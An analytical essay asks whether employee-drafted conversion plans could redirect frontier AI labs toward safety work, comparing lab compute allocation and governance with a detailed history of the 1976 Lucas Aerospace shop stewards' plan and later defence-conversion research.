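# Can employee-drafted conversion plans redirect frontier AI developers toward safety?

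## What a workforce conversion plan is, and how an AI lab sets its priorities

A workforce conversion plan is a proposal by a firm's employees to move its people, equipment and money from one line of work to another. The idea developed in the arms industry. In the best-known example, the Lucas Plan of 1976, shop stewards at the British manufacturer Lucas Aerospace responded to job cuts with designs for civilian products. Shop stewards are workers whom colleagues elect to represent them to management. Frontier AI developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Fifty years after the Lucas Plan, their staff are pressing them to take the dangers of those models more seriously. Could staff use a similar plan to redirect a lab toward safety work, meaning the research, testing, monitoring and security intended to keep AI systems from causing serious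 harm?

An employee-drafted conversion plan probably can't redirect a frontier AI developer toward safety by itself. Employees have at times stopped a project or changed a company's policy, and lab staff won several concessions in 2026. They have much less often decided where the money, people and machines went next. A plan needs a backer who can pay for it or make the firm carry it out, such as a customer, a government, a board, or a workforce that the firm cannot replace. AI researchers are harder to replace than most employees, which is the main reason to ask again, this time about AI labs, whether employees can redirect their employer.

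### Plans, petitions and refusals

A conversion plan differs from other kinds of employee pressure in that it sets out what the firm should do instead of its current work. Petitioners ask management for something and usually leave management to work out how to provide it. People who refuse a particular job, often while staying at the firm, need not have an alternative in mind. Strikers over pay want better terms for the same work. Whistleblowers give a regulator, a journalist or the public information about a danger or a wrong, and others decide what to do with it.

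A call for a lab to "spend more on safety" is a petition. A conversion plan would have to specify which engineers should move from capabilities work (work meant to make models more able) to monitoring, which chips they would take with them, what they would need to learn, the deadline, and the revenue the lab would give up. Staff know much of this, so they are well placed to draft the plan. But the detail also makes their proposal easier to dispute than a general appeal, because a manager can challenge each item and its costs.

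In practice, campaigns mix these forms. A group can attach a plan to a petition and threaten to refuse work if management ignores both. Distinguishing the forms is still useful, because otherwise we would credit a plan with what a threat achieved. All of them face the same obstacle, which labour lawyers call management prerogative. This is the employer's right to decide what the firm makes and where it invests without bargaining over those decisions.

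### Who divides a lab's compute and staff

Lab employees fight most over compute, the computing power that a lab divides among training, research, serving customers and safety work. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said compute had been scarce for years, and every team had people whose productivity depended directly on how much they had. He said the company's most intense internal conversations were about how to allocate it.

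Sam Altman remains OpenAI's chief executive, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, drawing on reporting by The Verge, describes Brockman as the person who runs day-to-day operations. In early December 2026, Brockman sent staff a memo that shows how a lab's leaders turn a financial aim into a rule for choosing projects. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, which relays Bloomberg's account, Brockman told staff to weigh a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it, and to plan six months ahead instead of two years. He chose "time-discounted revenue", roughly the present value of future sales, as the measure.

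A rule like that puts safety research at a disadvantage, because such research often has no customer and its benefits may come late or consist only of preventing something. The rule has exceptions, since Brockman said that OpenAI would keep making long-term bets such as drug development and investing in its most advanced reasoning models. He also told staff to embrace the pressures of a disciplined business but "resist those which get in the way of the mission", according to a Bloomberg passage quoted in *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026). Staff who wanted to defend a safety project could cite that line. But in the same passage, Brockman said the purpose of using compute more efficiently was to put more of it to "revenue-generating purposes".

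Investor pressure was behind the memo. Constantin reports that OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, and had revenue nearly 20% below target. Altman had already postponed the company's initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public, to 2027. *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026) recounts his explanation that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". That is a chief executive's own testimony that outside shareholders limit what a lab can do for safety. The explanation is also convenient for a company with disappointing sales, though it may still be true.

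Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, has tried to write some of this freedom into its constitution. The company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people whom its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who holds power:

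- A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the board.
- A company that the seven co-founders own holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.
- Employees other than the founders receive a special class of stock that carries votes on a few limited matters and no economic rights.

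These bodies choose and constrain the people who divide compute week by week, but don't divide it themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as leaving the founders in charge indefinitely, able to overrule the trust if employees side with them. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow its own development unless the whole industry does, because the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up AI research.

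Competition of this kind may constrain a lab more than its charter does. At a conference covered in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, Brockman suggested that the lab with the most compute will win if models keep improving at a similar rate across labs. An executive who believes that will see moving compute away from capabilities as giving a rival an advantage.

Suppliers and customers also constrain a lab's priorities. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has committed to spending at least $542 billion on compute and infrastructure, which it can hardly pay for without growing sales. Its three main cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also compete with it, invest in it and buy its products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when a cloud company sells access to a lab's model on the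 cloud company's machines, the lab may lack the operational control to switch those machines to research.

Governments also put pressure on the labs. OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes officials who find the labs hard to deal with, partly because any agreement now also has to satisfy the labs' leading scientists.

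It is difficult to tell from a lab's accounts how much of its compute goes to safety. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Anthropic's 2025 expenses were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and development compute and $2.7 billion for running models for customers, but it does not list safety separately. Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that research compute also covers small experiments, synthetic data and models that a lab never releases. It presumably includes a safety team's experiments too. Other safety costs are part of ordinary operations, such as the monitoring that OpenAI added in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Anyone drafting a conversion plan would first have to establish what the lab now spends on safety.

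### Four questions for every case

Employee campaigns produce many kinds of result, and their supporters and opponents tend to count different ones. Four questions make the cases comparable:

1. Did management answer the employees?
2. Did it reverse a decision?
3. Did it move money, staff or compute?
4. Did the change last?

A campaign can score well on the first two without redirecting any resources. Management can reply at length and meet a delegation without changing its plans, or cancel a contract and assign the same people to a similar one. Those outcomes may still be worth having, because an answer on the record gives later campaigners something to cite, and the cancelled project may have been harmful. But a conversion plan proposes where resources should go, so it should be judged by whether they went there and stayed.

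OpenAI has published unusually direct evidence that a lab can halt a project without changing its priorities. On August 7, 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company confined work on Astra to higher-security research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks the chips it was using for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from a score. In the following week, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. Those percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using roughly a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

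This evidence covers one week at one company, and management imposed the restriction for security reasons, not in response to an employee campaign. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution. Still, the same mechanism should hold wherever compute is scarce. When a lab blocks one use, the chips go to the next use on its existing list of priorities. Employees who force a lab to drop a project therefore change its direction only if they also change what comes next. OpenAI similarly concludes that debates about pacing (deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development) should also cover how best to use the compute that new controls free up.

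How long a change lasts is a separate question, because a lab can easily announce a commitment and later take the compute back. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled a public promise of compute to an earlier safety team. OpenAI's available compute has also risen significantly since 2025, so a safety team there could receive more chips every quarter while its share shrank. A plan should therefore count as having moved compute only if theSafety team gets a larger share than before, or at least more compute than it would otherwise have had.

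In all four answers, it is also hard to tell whether employees caused the change. Executives who change course after a petition may have had other reasons, and Curi's sources close to the labs say that leaders also adapted to political backlash and scrutiny of safety incidents. The strongest evidence comes from the few cases in which the timing, documents or participants' accounts tie the change to what employees did.

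### Voice and exit

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard terms for what dissatisfied people can do about an organisation. Exit means leaving, as when a customer switches brands or an employee resigns. Voice means staying and trying to change things by complaining, arguing or organising. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at once and so gives voice time to work.

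The option of exit can strengthen or weaken voice. Managers listen more to people who could leave, so a credible threat of exit strengthens voice. But when leaving is easy, those who care most about the problem tend to leave first, and the organisation loses its most determined critics. A lab may find it easier to carry on as before if its most worried researchers resign.

A conversion plan is an elaborate form of voice, since its drafters assume that they will be there to carry it out. Refusal is harder to classify as either exit or voice, because an engineer who declines one project may stay at the firm to work on others. Even a resignation can serve as voice. Curi reports that when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in 2026 and publicly criticised the company's safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns.

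Where people go when they exit matters more in AI than Hirschman's examples suggest. A researcher who quits one lab's capabilities team for a rival's hurts the first employer but may leave the field as a whole unchanged.

### Where the factory comparison is weak

Lucas's shop stewards wrote their plan because the company planned to cut thousands of jobs. Labs have the opposite problem. Curi describes top researchers as in extraordinarily short supply, with pay packages reaching hundreds of millions of dollars for the most elite, and quotes an OpenAI investor as saying that chief executives must put safety first to keep them. Lab researchers who threaten to leave therefore have leverage that workers facing redundancy never had. Not everyone on the payroll shares this leverage, and it does not guarantee protection. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive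 information, when its researchers' influence was at its height.

Scarcity also removes part of the motive for a conversion plan. A plan to save jobs gives a whole workforce a material interest in it, including people with no opinion about the product. Lab staff who want more safety work are mostly acting on a belief about risk that their colleagues may not share. Many also receive pay that vests over time, so a plan that reduced their employer's growth could cost them money.

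The cost to the employer differs too. When a firm is shedding workers, its employees can propose new uses for capacity that management has already decided it can spare. At an AI lab, several groups want every chip. By Forlini's figures, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute. This average is a poor guide to what one more chip would earn, but it suggests why managers would see a large transfer of compute to safety as expensive.

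In another respect, conversion should be far easier at a lab. A factory needs new tools, suppliers and buyers to switch from aircraft components to heat pumps, whereas OpenAI's researchers put blocked compute to other uses within a week. Many of the skills also carry over, because people who train models and people who test them for dangerous behaviour use much the same software. The drawback is that a lab can reverse these changes just as quickly.

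Safety work and capabilities work also overlap, whereas a heat pump is clearly not a weapon. OpenAI argues that the automated AI researcher it is building could also do safety research, and elsewhere it says that growth funds safety. Both arguments may be right, but a lab could also use them to count a great deal of capabilities spending as a contribution to safety. A conversion plan would therefore need definitions strict enough to prevent a lab from relabelling capabilities work as safety work.

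Lab employees with a plan may find allies very near the top of the company, whereas the stewards at Lucas faced a hostile management. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). But such allies work under the same competitive pressure as everyone else. Pachocki addressed his appeal to the industry, presumably because he doubts that one lab can slow down alone.

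The last difference may grow quickly, because a factory could not replace its engineers with its own product, but an AI lab may be able to. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour. People still set the research priorities there, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A lab therefore still needs its researchers' judgment for now. If that need shrinks, researchers who threaten to withhold their judgment will have less leverage, so employees who want to redirect a lab may have more power today than in two or three years.

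## The Lucas Plan: what the workers proposed and why the company refused

Lucas Aerospace made aircraft systems such as fuel controls, generators and engine starters, and about half of its work was military. Its parent company, Lucas Industries, was a British multinational with about 80,000 employees. In the 1960s the group bought rival aerospace businesses with the help of government grants, then began cutting their staff. Elliott (1977), in *The Lucas Aerospace Workers' Campaign*, puts the workforce at 18,000 in 1970 and about 13,000 in 1974. About 5,000 workers had therefore gone before the drafting started, though later accounts often credit the plan to all 18,000.

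Those who remained had reason to expect more cuts. When Rolls-Royce, a major customer, went bankrupt in 1971, some 2,000 Lucas workers lost their jobs almost overnight. Labour returned to power in 1974 promising to spend less on defence. That year, Lucas's management said it would make its major investments overseas and keep Britain more or less on "a care and maintenance basis".

### A committee that the company did not recognise

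Thirteen unions represented the workers at 17 sites, and each union bargained for its own members, so management could settle with one group at a time. *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* (McLoughlin, 2017) traces the stewards' first joint meetings to 1969. By 1972 they had a standing combine committee, a body of shop stewards from the company's different unions and sites. Each site had one vote, and local stewards could reject the committee's recommendations. Managers sometimes met the committee but never accepted it as a negotiating body.

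The committee established its reputation in a 1972 pay dispute at Burnley in Lancashire, the largest site. Doyle, in *1976* (2006), describes a 13-week strike, while Smith (2014), in *Socially Useful Production*, describes a lock-out that the workers answered by occupying the factory. Both say the Burnley workers won because other Lucas sites backed them. By Doyle's account, the committee collected money and called short stoppages at the plants where they would cost the company most. The Burnley workers got a rise 167% larger than the one their national officials had negotiated.

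Sympathy action of this kind had worked in pay disputes but had done much less to prevent redundancies, because a strike is a weak threat to a company that already wants less work from the strikers. The stewards wrote that the traditional way of fighting for jobs "had not been particularly successful".

In November 1974 about 33 shop stewards met Tony Benn, the industry secretary and the cabinet's main enthusiast for workers' control, to discuss nationalising Lucas Aerospace. Benn warned them that more military projects might be cancelled and suggested that they think about other products their members could make. He wrote in his diary that it was "one of the most inspiring meetings I have ever attended". His junior minister Gerald Kaufman disagreed and later mocked Benn's enchantment with shop stewards. Benn had left the department by the time the stewards published their plan, so they no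 longer had their one reliable supporter there.

Ministers were then promoting planning agreements, under which a company would discuss its long-term plans with the government and receive grants and tax concessions in return. Management would normally write the plan, but the Lucas stewards decided to write one themselves, seek government money for it, and then negotiate it with the company as they would a wage claim.

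### How the stewards drafted the plan

The stewards began by asking outsiders for ideas. Ernie Scarbrow, the committee's secretary, wrote to universities, unions and environmental groups, 180 of them by Smith's count and 150 by Elliott's. Only three replies were useful. Dave Elliott, a physicist at the Open University who wrote the 1977 pamphlet, suggested renewable energy and energy-saving products. Meredith Thring of Queen Mary College proposed remote-controlled machines for work in dangerous places, and Richard Fletcher of North East London Polytechnic proposed a bus that could also run on rails. Scarbrow was disappointed and called the finished plan "largely our own work", although the stewards used all three suggestions.

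The stewards' own colleagues had much more to offer. The committee sent each site a questionnaire about its equipment, its workers' skills and how it organised work. Project teams then looked for products that the site could make, considering factors such as its layout and location. To prompt more ideas, the committee circulated technical reviews of fields such as energy, transport and medical equipment. Stewards also asked possible customers and community groups what people needed.

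The method worked partly because knowledge of the company was scattered. A later working party of union representatives found that most staff involved in designing metal castings did not know what the company's foundry in Coventry could make. The Labour MP Audrey Wise told the Commons about this finding in February 1979, according to *Lucas Aerospace* in Hansard, Parliament's official record.

The stewards spent about a year drafting the plan, which described some 150 product ideas in five or six volumes of around 200 pages each. They also proposed retraining, mixed teams of designers and shop-floor workers, and courses to occupy people when orders were short. They launched the plan in January 1976 at a crowded press conference above a Fleet Street pub.

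The Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Stewards Committee's *Corporate Plan* (1976), a 53-page summary, gives two aims: to protect members' right to work if aerospace shrank further, and to include some products that would be useful to the community. Its tone is less utopian than the plan's reputation suggests. The stewards described Lucas's attitude to its employees and to society as "no worse than that of its international competitors". They also did not expect one company to change much alone, because they thought progress would be minimal while profits came first, and they concluded that "the question is a political one, whether we like it or not".

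The workers sometimes made a very specific case for a product. For buses and coaches they proposed a retarder, an electromagnetic brake on the drive shaft that keeps working when ordinary brakes overheat. They cited a May 1975 coach crash in Yorkshire that killed 32 people, braking rules the European Community was introducing, and an estimate that only a tenth of Britain's 75,000 buses and coaches had the device.

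About half of the products looked profitable, and the stewards expected the company to take those and drop the rest. To prevent this, they showed management only an outline with 12 products, chosen so that several sites would have to cooperate to make them. This protected the committee's unity, but it also ruled out a trial at one factory, which would have been the easiest step for a cautious manager to agree to.

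### Three products and what became of them

A heat pump moves heat into a building from outside, like a refrigerator in reverse, so it uses less fuel than generating the heat. Lucas already had experience with the technology. In July 1976 more than 200 workers attended a teach-in at Burnley, along with several local managers who privately thought Lucas had relied on defence contracts for too long. Two months later the Burnley managers agreed to a heat pump programme, and in January 1977 they approved two gas-powered prototypes, which were later tested in council houses in Milton Keynes.

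Elliott called this a major breakthrough but noted that full production would need other sites, such as the electronics plant in Birmingham. The heat pump never reached full production. According to *Lucas Aerospace Plan*, an undated article on a Marxist website, the company rejected it as incompatible with its product range. The article also reports a claim by Burnley workers that American consultants had told Lucas to expect a European market of about £1,000 million by the late 1980s. If true, Lucas may have turned down a large opportunity, but this second-hand forecast covers the whole market and is weak evidence of the share a newcomer from aerospace could have won.

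The road-rail vehicle started as Fletcher's idea. Trains with steel wheels need nearly flat track, which is expensive to build. A light vehicle with rubber tyres can climb steeper slopes, and if it can leave the rails it can also serve places that have lost their railway. Workers built a prototype using what Smith calls "borrowed" company time and equipment, and the polytechnic developed it further. It was especially useful for publicity. Campaigners drove it around the country with other prototypes on board and asked visitors what they would like to see made. Nobody put it into commercial production in Britain, though some people in Germany showed interest and two Japanese companies tried out a similar bus in 2008.

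In the hybrid power pack, a small petrol engine running at constant speed would have charged batteries that drove a car's electric motor. The stewards expected it to save up to half the fuel and cut toxic emissions by 80%. Manufacturers have since sold many hybrid cars, so it was a good technical bet. In May 1978, more than two years after the plan's publication, the transport secretary, William Rodgers, told Parliament that his department had "now received a summary" of it and that officials would consider its transport proposals urgently (Hansard, 1978). A week later, the environment secretary, Peter Shore, gave nearly the same answer about the power pack (Hansard, 1978). Lucas Aerospace never brought the power pack to market.

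### The company's reply

Management replied in writing on 24 April 1976. It said that recent defence cuts had had little effect on Lucas Aerospace, and that the company would stay in aerospace and defence while widening its international markets. It argued that the only way to secure jobs in a market economy was to make the products the company was best at making efficiently and profitably. It was willing to look at other fields that used a similar level of technology. It also rejected the idea that aircraft were less useful to society than kidney machines, arguing that people needed civil aircraft for business and pleasure and the country needed military ones for defence.

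The company had reasonable commercial grounds for refusing. It expected about £200 million of military orders over the following decade, and its sales had just risen from £71 million to £90 million. McLoughlin concedes that management had a point about the defence cuts, which the government planned to phase in over five years and would remove only about 4% of the industry's jobs. By 1979 several new airliner programmes had improved the outlook further.

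The company's reply proved unreliable as a promise about jobs. Almost exactly two years after the stewards published their plan, Lucas announced that it would close its Liverpool, Bradford and Coventry sites. Demand for aircraft systems did not ensure demand for British workers to make them. Wise told MPs that the fuel systems made in Liverpool were selling well for an associated Lucas company in Germany.

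Management also avoided talking to the stewards as a group. It sent its reply to individual union officials instead of the committee, and referred the ideas to consultation at each site. The company denied that it had rejected the whole plan, but the stewards saw its response as an attempt to divide them. *Uneasy Peace at Lucas* (Phillips, 1976), published in the managers' magazine *Industrial Management*, warned that the company's handling of the plan could endanger the coming pay talks. In 1977, the committee's newspaper reported that managers were lending company premises to a breakaway committee of manual workers.

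The two sides finally debated the plan in a television studio in 1978. The magazine had supported the principles behind the plan two years earlier, and after the broadcast it ran an editorial headed *Lucas workers deserve better than this* (1978).

### Ministers and unions pass the plan on

After the company's refusal, Scarbrow wrote to Eric Varley, Benn's successor. Kaufman replied, telling him to use "the accepted trade union machinery". The company had given him similar advice. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of unions, was sympathetic and advised the committee to approach the company again. When the stewards did so, enclosing the TUC's letter, management answered that it did not recognise them.

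Ministers also had substantive objections. Les Huckfield, a junior industry minister, praised the stewards' initiative but told left-wing colleagues in the Labour Party that a large move from military to civilian work would take about five years. He said Lucas would need to find or win markets, often through years of heavy investment, and that the new jobs must not come at the expense of workers at firms already supplying those markets. He also stressed that arms exports, worth about £850 million a year, depended on Britain's own forces buying the same equipment. McLoughlin, who had access to declassified government files, concludes that ministers feared the committee would disrupt an industry they valued for jobs, exports and Britain's part in the Cold War.

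The national unions were divided. TASS, which represented technical staff, put parts of the plan into its 1976 wage claim at Lucas. It asked how much the company would spend on socially useful products and called for a 40% increase in the output of kidney machines, which Lucas already made. By 1978, however, its general secretary was telling officials in a circular that the plan was "not the official policy of TASS". Each union had its own chain of authority from its members to its national executive, and a committee that cut across the unions competed with that authority even when the committee's ideas were popular. Huckfield told MPs that one level of the unions had urged his department to take up the plan and another had warned it not to.

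Relations improved when closures became imminent. In 1978 official union representatives joined a working party that proposed eight products for the threatened sites. It also calculated that modernising the Coventry foundry would cost £200,000, not the £500,000 the company had said. But managers at some sites told staff to give the working party no information. In February 1979 the government brought the company and the unions together, as ministers had first suggested in March 1977. The meeting made little progress, and three months later Labour lost the general election.

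### What the campaign won

Any count of the jobs the stewards saved depends on which disputes are treated as part of the plan. The most detailed early accounts are by writers with opposing views. Elliott was advising the committee, while Albury (1979), in *Alternative plans and revolutionary strategy*, thought the whole approach distracted workers from fighting capitalism. Elliott is the main source for the first three disputes below and Albury for the last.

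| Threat | What the stewards did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hemel Hempstead, June 1975: 480 jobs | Wrote a 40-page market study, banned overtime, threatened to occupy the plant | Management reversed its decision and no jobs went |
| Marston Green, Birmingham, October 1975: two-thirds of 400 jobs | Wrote a short plan for new products | The company found other aerospace work; Albury counts 37 voluntary redundancies |
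| Liverpool, Birmingham and Burnley, February 1977: about 1,100 jobs | Banned overtime, stopped some parts from moving, threatened strikes | No redundancies by November 1977 |
| Merseyside, 1978: 2,000 jobs | Publicised an alternative plan | 1,500 jobs went; government investment saved the rest |

Hemel Hempstead was the clearest success, and it came before the full plan existed. Managers there wanted to stop making industrial ball screws, precision parts that turn rotation into straight-line movement. The stewards showed that more than 70% of past output had gone abroad and that the company had left customers' orders unanswered for months. Lord Beswick, an industry minister, called their study the most impressive work he had seen from trade unionists. Albury later mistook this for praise of the corporate plan. But the stewards were defending a product that Lucas already made and customers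 already wanted. They had also banned overtime, so their success can't be credited to the market study alone.

The 1977 action gained the workers some time, though only about a year for Liverpool. The overall workforce kept shrinking, to about 11,000 by early 1979 according to one MP. Management had answered the stewards, reversed one major decision, and for a while put a little money into heat pumps, but it did not change the company's direction.

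The campaign lasted longer outside Lucas. In October 1977 the stewards and North East London Polytechnic set up the Centre for Alternative Industrial and Technological Systems (CAITS) with charitable funding. They hoped working prototypes would strengthen their bargaining position with management, and CAITS also helped workers at other companies write plans. The Lucas experience influenced researchers in Scandinavia who were developing ways for workers to help design the computer systems they would use.

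Mike Cooley, the design engineer who had become the plan's best-known spokesman, lost his job at Lucas in 1981. Smith writes that the company "effectively" sacked him. Cooley then became technology director of the Greater London Enterprise Board, which the left-wing Greater London Council had set up to invest in local firms. There he had a public budget, which the stewards had always lacked. The board spent £4 million on five Technology Networks, workshops where Londoners could use machine tools and get technical help with their own products.

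The networks produced some good designs and a few businesses. One group developed controllers that made the large refrigerators at the council's headquarters more efficient, but the refrigerators' manufacturer resisted them because it would have earned less from maintenance. An electric bicycle found investors in Germany and Italy. Many other prototypes needed more money to manufacture than the board could provide. Staff at the energy network decided that inventing things was the wrong priority, since the technology for warm homes already existed and people lacked the money and political support to install it. They turned to energy audits and campaigning. Central government abolished the council in 1986, and most of the experiment ended with it.

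### Why the plan failed

Most people have learned about the plan from *Lucas: A New Trade Unionism in the Making?* (1982), by Hilary Wainwright and Dave Elliott. The book draws on long recollections from committee members and is still the fullest account of how the committee worked. Wainwright and Elliott were also close to the committee. Elliott had answered the stewards' first appeal and then advised them, and the National Archives' catalogue entry for the research papers, *Lucas Aerospace 'Open Door' Project*, notes that the researchers worked closely with the committee. McLoughlin finds the book's tone often bitter towards the Labour government, which had handed the stewards over to unsympathetic unions. Wainwright and Elliott were better placed to explain what the stewards wanted than what Lucas's directors were thinking.

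Many of the stewards believed that the directors would rather lose money than share control over what the company made. *The Engineer*, which Elliott describes as fairly conservative, found this plausible and accused Lucas of scuttling "potentially profitable ideas". The company's behaviour is also consistent with this view. It would discuss products with local representatives but not with the committee, and it refused to develop the Hobcart, a simple vehicle that an apprentice had designed for children with spina bifida, on the grounds that it was incompatible with the company's range. However, a board with a strong order book could have refused 150 unfamiliar products regardless of who proposed them. Hostility to shared control is therefore a better explanation for the company's refusal to meet the committee than for its refusal to diversify.

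The products and their markets were the plan's weakest part. The stewards accepted that about half of their proposals would not make a profit by ordinary accounting. They left marketing to the company and also asked it to take the financial risk. Their intended customers were often public bodies, such as the health service and housing departments, so in effect they were asking the government to move money from the defence budget to other departments. No minister agreed to do that. The article *Lucas Aerospace Plan* argues that nothing was wrong with the technology, which may be largely true, but the products still needed customers.

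London's Technology Networks give some idea of what would have happened without the opposition of Lucas's directors. Sympathetic people ran the networks with public money, and they still struggled to find investors and buyers. The comparison is limited because the networks had nothing like Lucas's factories or engineers. Brian Padgett, who worked for an offshoot of the networks that matched designs with manufacturers, blamed the stewards' dependence on one firm. He told Smith that their ideas were too diverse for "a single client with clearly defined markets". His organisation offered designs to many companies and lasted until 2002.

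The lack of official union backing clearly delayed the stewards. It gave managers and ministers a procedural reason not to deal with them, which both used for years. *Lucas Plan*, a short history by the archive MayDay Rooms, concludes that the government and the unions were unable to put enough pressure on management. McLoughlin's evidence suggests that the ministers, at least, were unwilling rather than unable. But the official unions did take part in the 1978 working party, and the company still closed sites. Earlier recognition might have got the stewards a meeting in 1976, but it would not have given Lucas a reason to accept their plan.

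Doyle, who writes as an anarchist, thinks the stewards abandoned the method that had worked at Burnley. After the rejection they lobbied MPs and union leaders, consulted their members less, and let their news-sheet lapse. The table partly supports him, since the two disputes with the most industrial action went best. Albury adds that winning control over products takes the same strength as winning a wage claim, so a plan can't replace a workforce that is able to stop production. But the members may not have been willing to strike for heat pumps. The stewards themselves doubted that they could mobilise people before redundancies were close, so their main strategy was to publish early and wait.

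Support on the shop floor was probably thinner than the campaign's admirers assume. Albury claims that manual and clerical workers had almost no part in drafting such plans. In a comment under Doyle's article, a man who says he worked at Lucas from 1959 to 1990 recalls that nobody properly explained the scheme in his area, where skilled men dominated the unions. But Elliott reports mass meetings and growing support after the company's reply. Enthusiasm varied from site to site, as Elliott also says, and Burnley may have been unusual.

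In a fiftieth-anniversary assessment, Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2026) concludes that the plan failed to stop the layoffs but still mattered as a challenge to the owners' right to impose them. Smith likewise warns against treating the plan as a total failure, because its ideas about involving workers and users in design spread widely. Both are fair judgements of the plan's influence, but it failed to redirect the company, mainly because nobody who could pay or compel Lucas required it to adopt the plan.

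The government came closest to having that power. In June 1978 it offered Lucas about £8 million in grants and new factories for Liverpool and Bradford, which were to provide at least 900 jobs. Huckfield admitted to MPs that there would still be a net loss of jobs. When an MP asked him to confirm that his department had consulted management and not the stewards, he answered that such discussions were normally confidential. Ministers wanted a planning agreement with Lucas, which could have covered some of the stewards' products. According to Huckfield in Hansard, the industry secretary wrote to the company about one in July, after the government had announced the money.

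## Defence conversion after Lucas: who would buy the new product?

The stewards at Lucas had designs, machines and skilled colleagues, but nobody had promised to buy what they wanted to make. Employees who wrote plans at other firms in the following decades often had the same problem. To sell an unfamiliar product, a firm has to find customers, cover its costs until sales come in, and employ people who can sell and service it. An arms manufacturer may be excellent at engineering but poorly equipped to do this outside its own market, because it has organised itself around one buyer.

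Wulf (1987) defines conversion in the strict sense as the planned reuse of skills and resources that went into weapons. A company that merely buys or starts a civilian business is diversifying, which it can do while laying off its arms workers. Several of the best-known successes were diversification. The distinction matters to employees who write a plan because they usually want to keep their jobs as well as change the product.

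### How selling to one buyer shapes a firm

*Forging a Peace Economy in Minnesota* (Maki, Bolan and Akhavi-Pour, 1991) compared conversions in six countries for a state task force at the end of the Cold War. The task force wanted conversion to succeed, so it had no motive to exaggerate the obstacles. It found many, few of which involved making the product.

Pricing was one obstacle to selling civilian products. Arms firms tend to set a price by adding a margin to their costs. Suppose a component costs $100 to make and the firm adds 8%, charging $108 and earning $8. If engineers add a refinement that costs another $20, the price rises to $129.60 and the profit to $9.60. In a civilian market where rivals charge $108, the same refinement turns an $8 profit into a $12 loss. Real defence contracts are more complicated, but engineers who work under them for years learn to put performance ahead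 of cost.

Arms firms also had large departments for dealing with the Pentagon but hardly anyone who could deal with dozens of buyers at once. Some neglected installation and repair. A plant used to building one unit with a thousand parts had trouble testing thousands of units with few parts each. Maki and colleagues cite an estimate by the director of the National Science Foundation that weapons firms took up to five times as long as commercial companies to develop a product.

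Managers and engineers had much more trouble adapting than production workers. This is awkward for an employee-drafted plan, because often the people who would have to change most did not write it.

### Melman's committees and the economists' objections

Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, was the leading American advocate of conversion. He thought that military contracting had trained a generation of managers to tolerate high costs, and that they would not prepare for peace voluntarily. As long as another contract seemed possible, a manager would do better to lobby for it than to plan to do without it. Melman therefore wanted a law requiring every sizeable military plant to set up an alternative-use committee, with workers and managers equally represented, to draw up a plan for civilian work before any contract ended.

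The successful firms that Maki and colleagues studied needed at least two years to adjust to commercial markets, but a government can cancel a weapon much faster. So a committee that starts work after the cancellation will probably still be drafting its plan when the layoffs begin. Melman also wanted managers and engineers to retrain, for the reasons the pricing example suggests.

Many economists who studied the arms industry doubted that conversion would work. Murray Weidenbaum, who had worked at Boeing and later advised President Reagan, argued that arms firms lacked marketing experience and the ability to produce large volumes cheaply. If so, it may be better to let people and capital move to companies that already have those abilities. Managers at Raytheon, an electronics and missile company, thought it pointless to plan for cutbacks because technology changes too quickly, and they said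 that the rules on defence contracts left no money for such planning. Incentives are also a problem, since committee members can propose a product without risking their own money.

The Minnesota research used a computer model of the state's economy, in which cutting military purchasing by 25% and spending the savings on social services and infrastructure produced a net gain of 9,424 jobs. Durable-goods manufacturing still lost 4,233. An economy can therefore recover from arms cuts without converting any plants, but many of the new jobs will go to people other than those laid off. Research on layoffs after the Vietnam War found that weapons workers had lost half their salary on average a year later, an average that includes those who had not found work. The economists may have been right about the cheapest way to replace lost output, but Melman had the better answer for older skilled workers.

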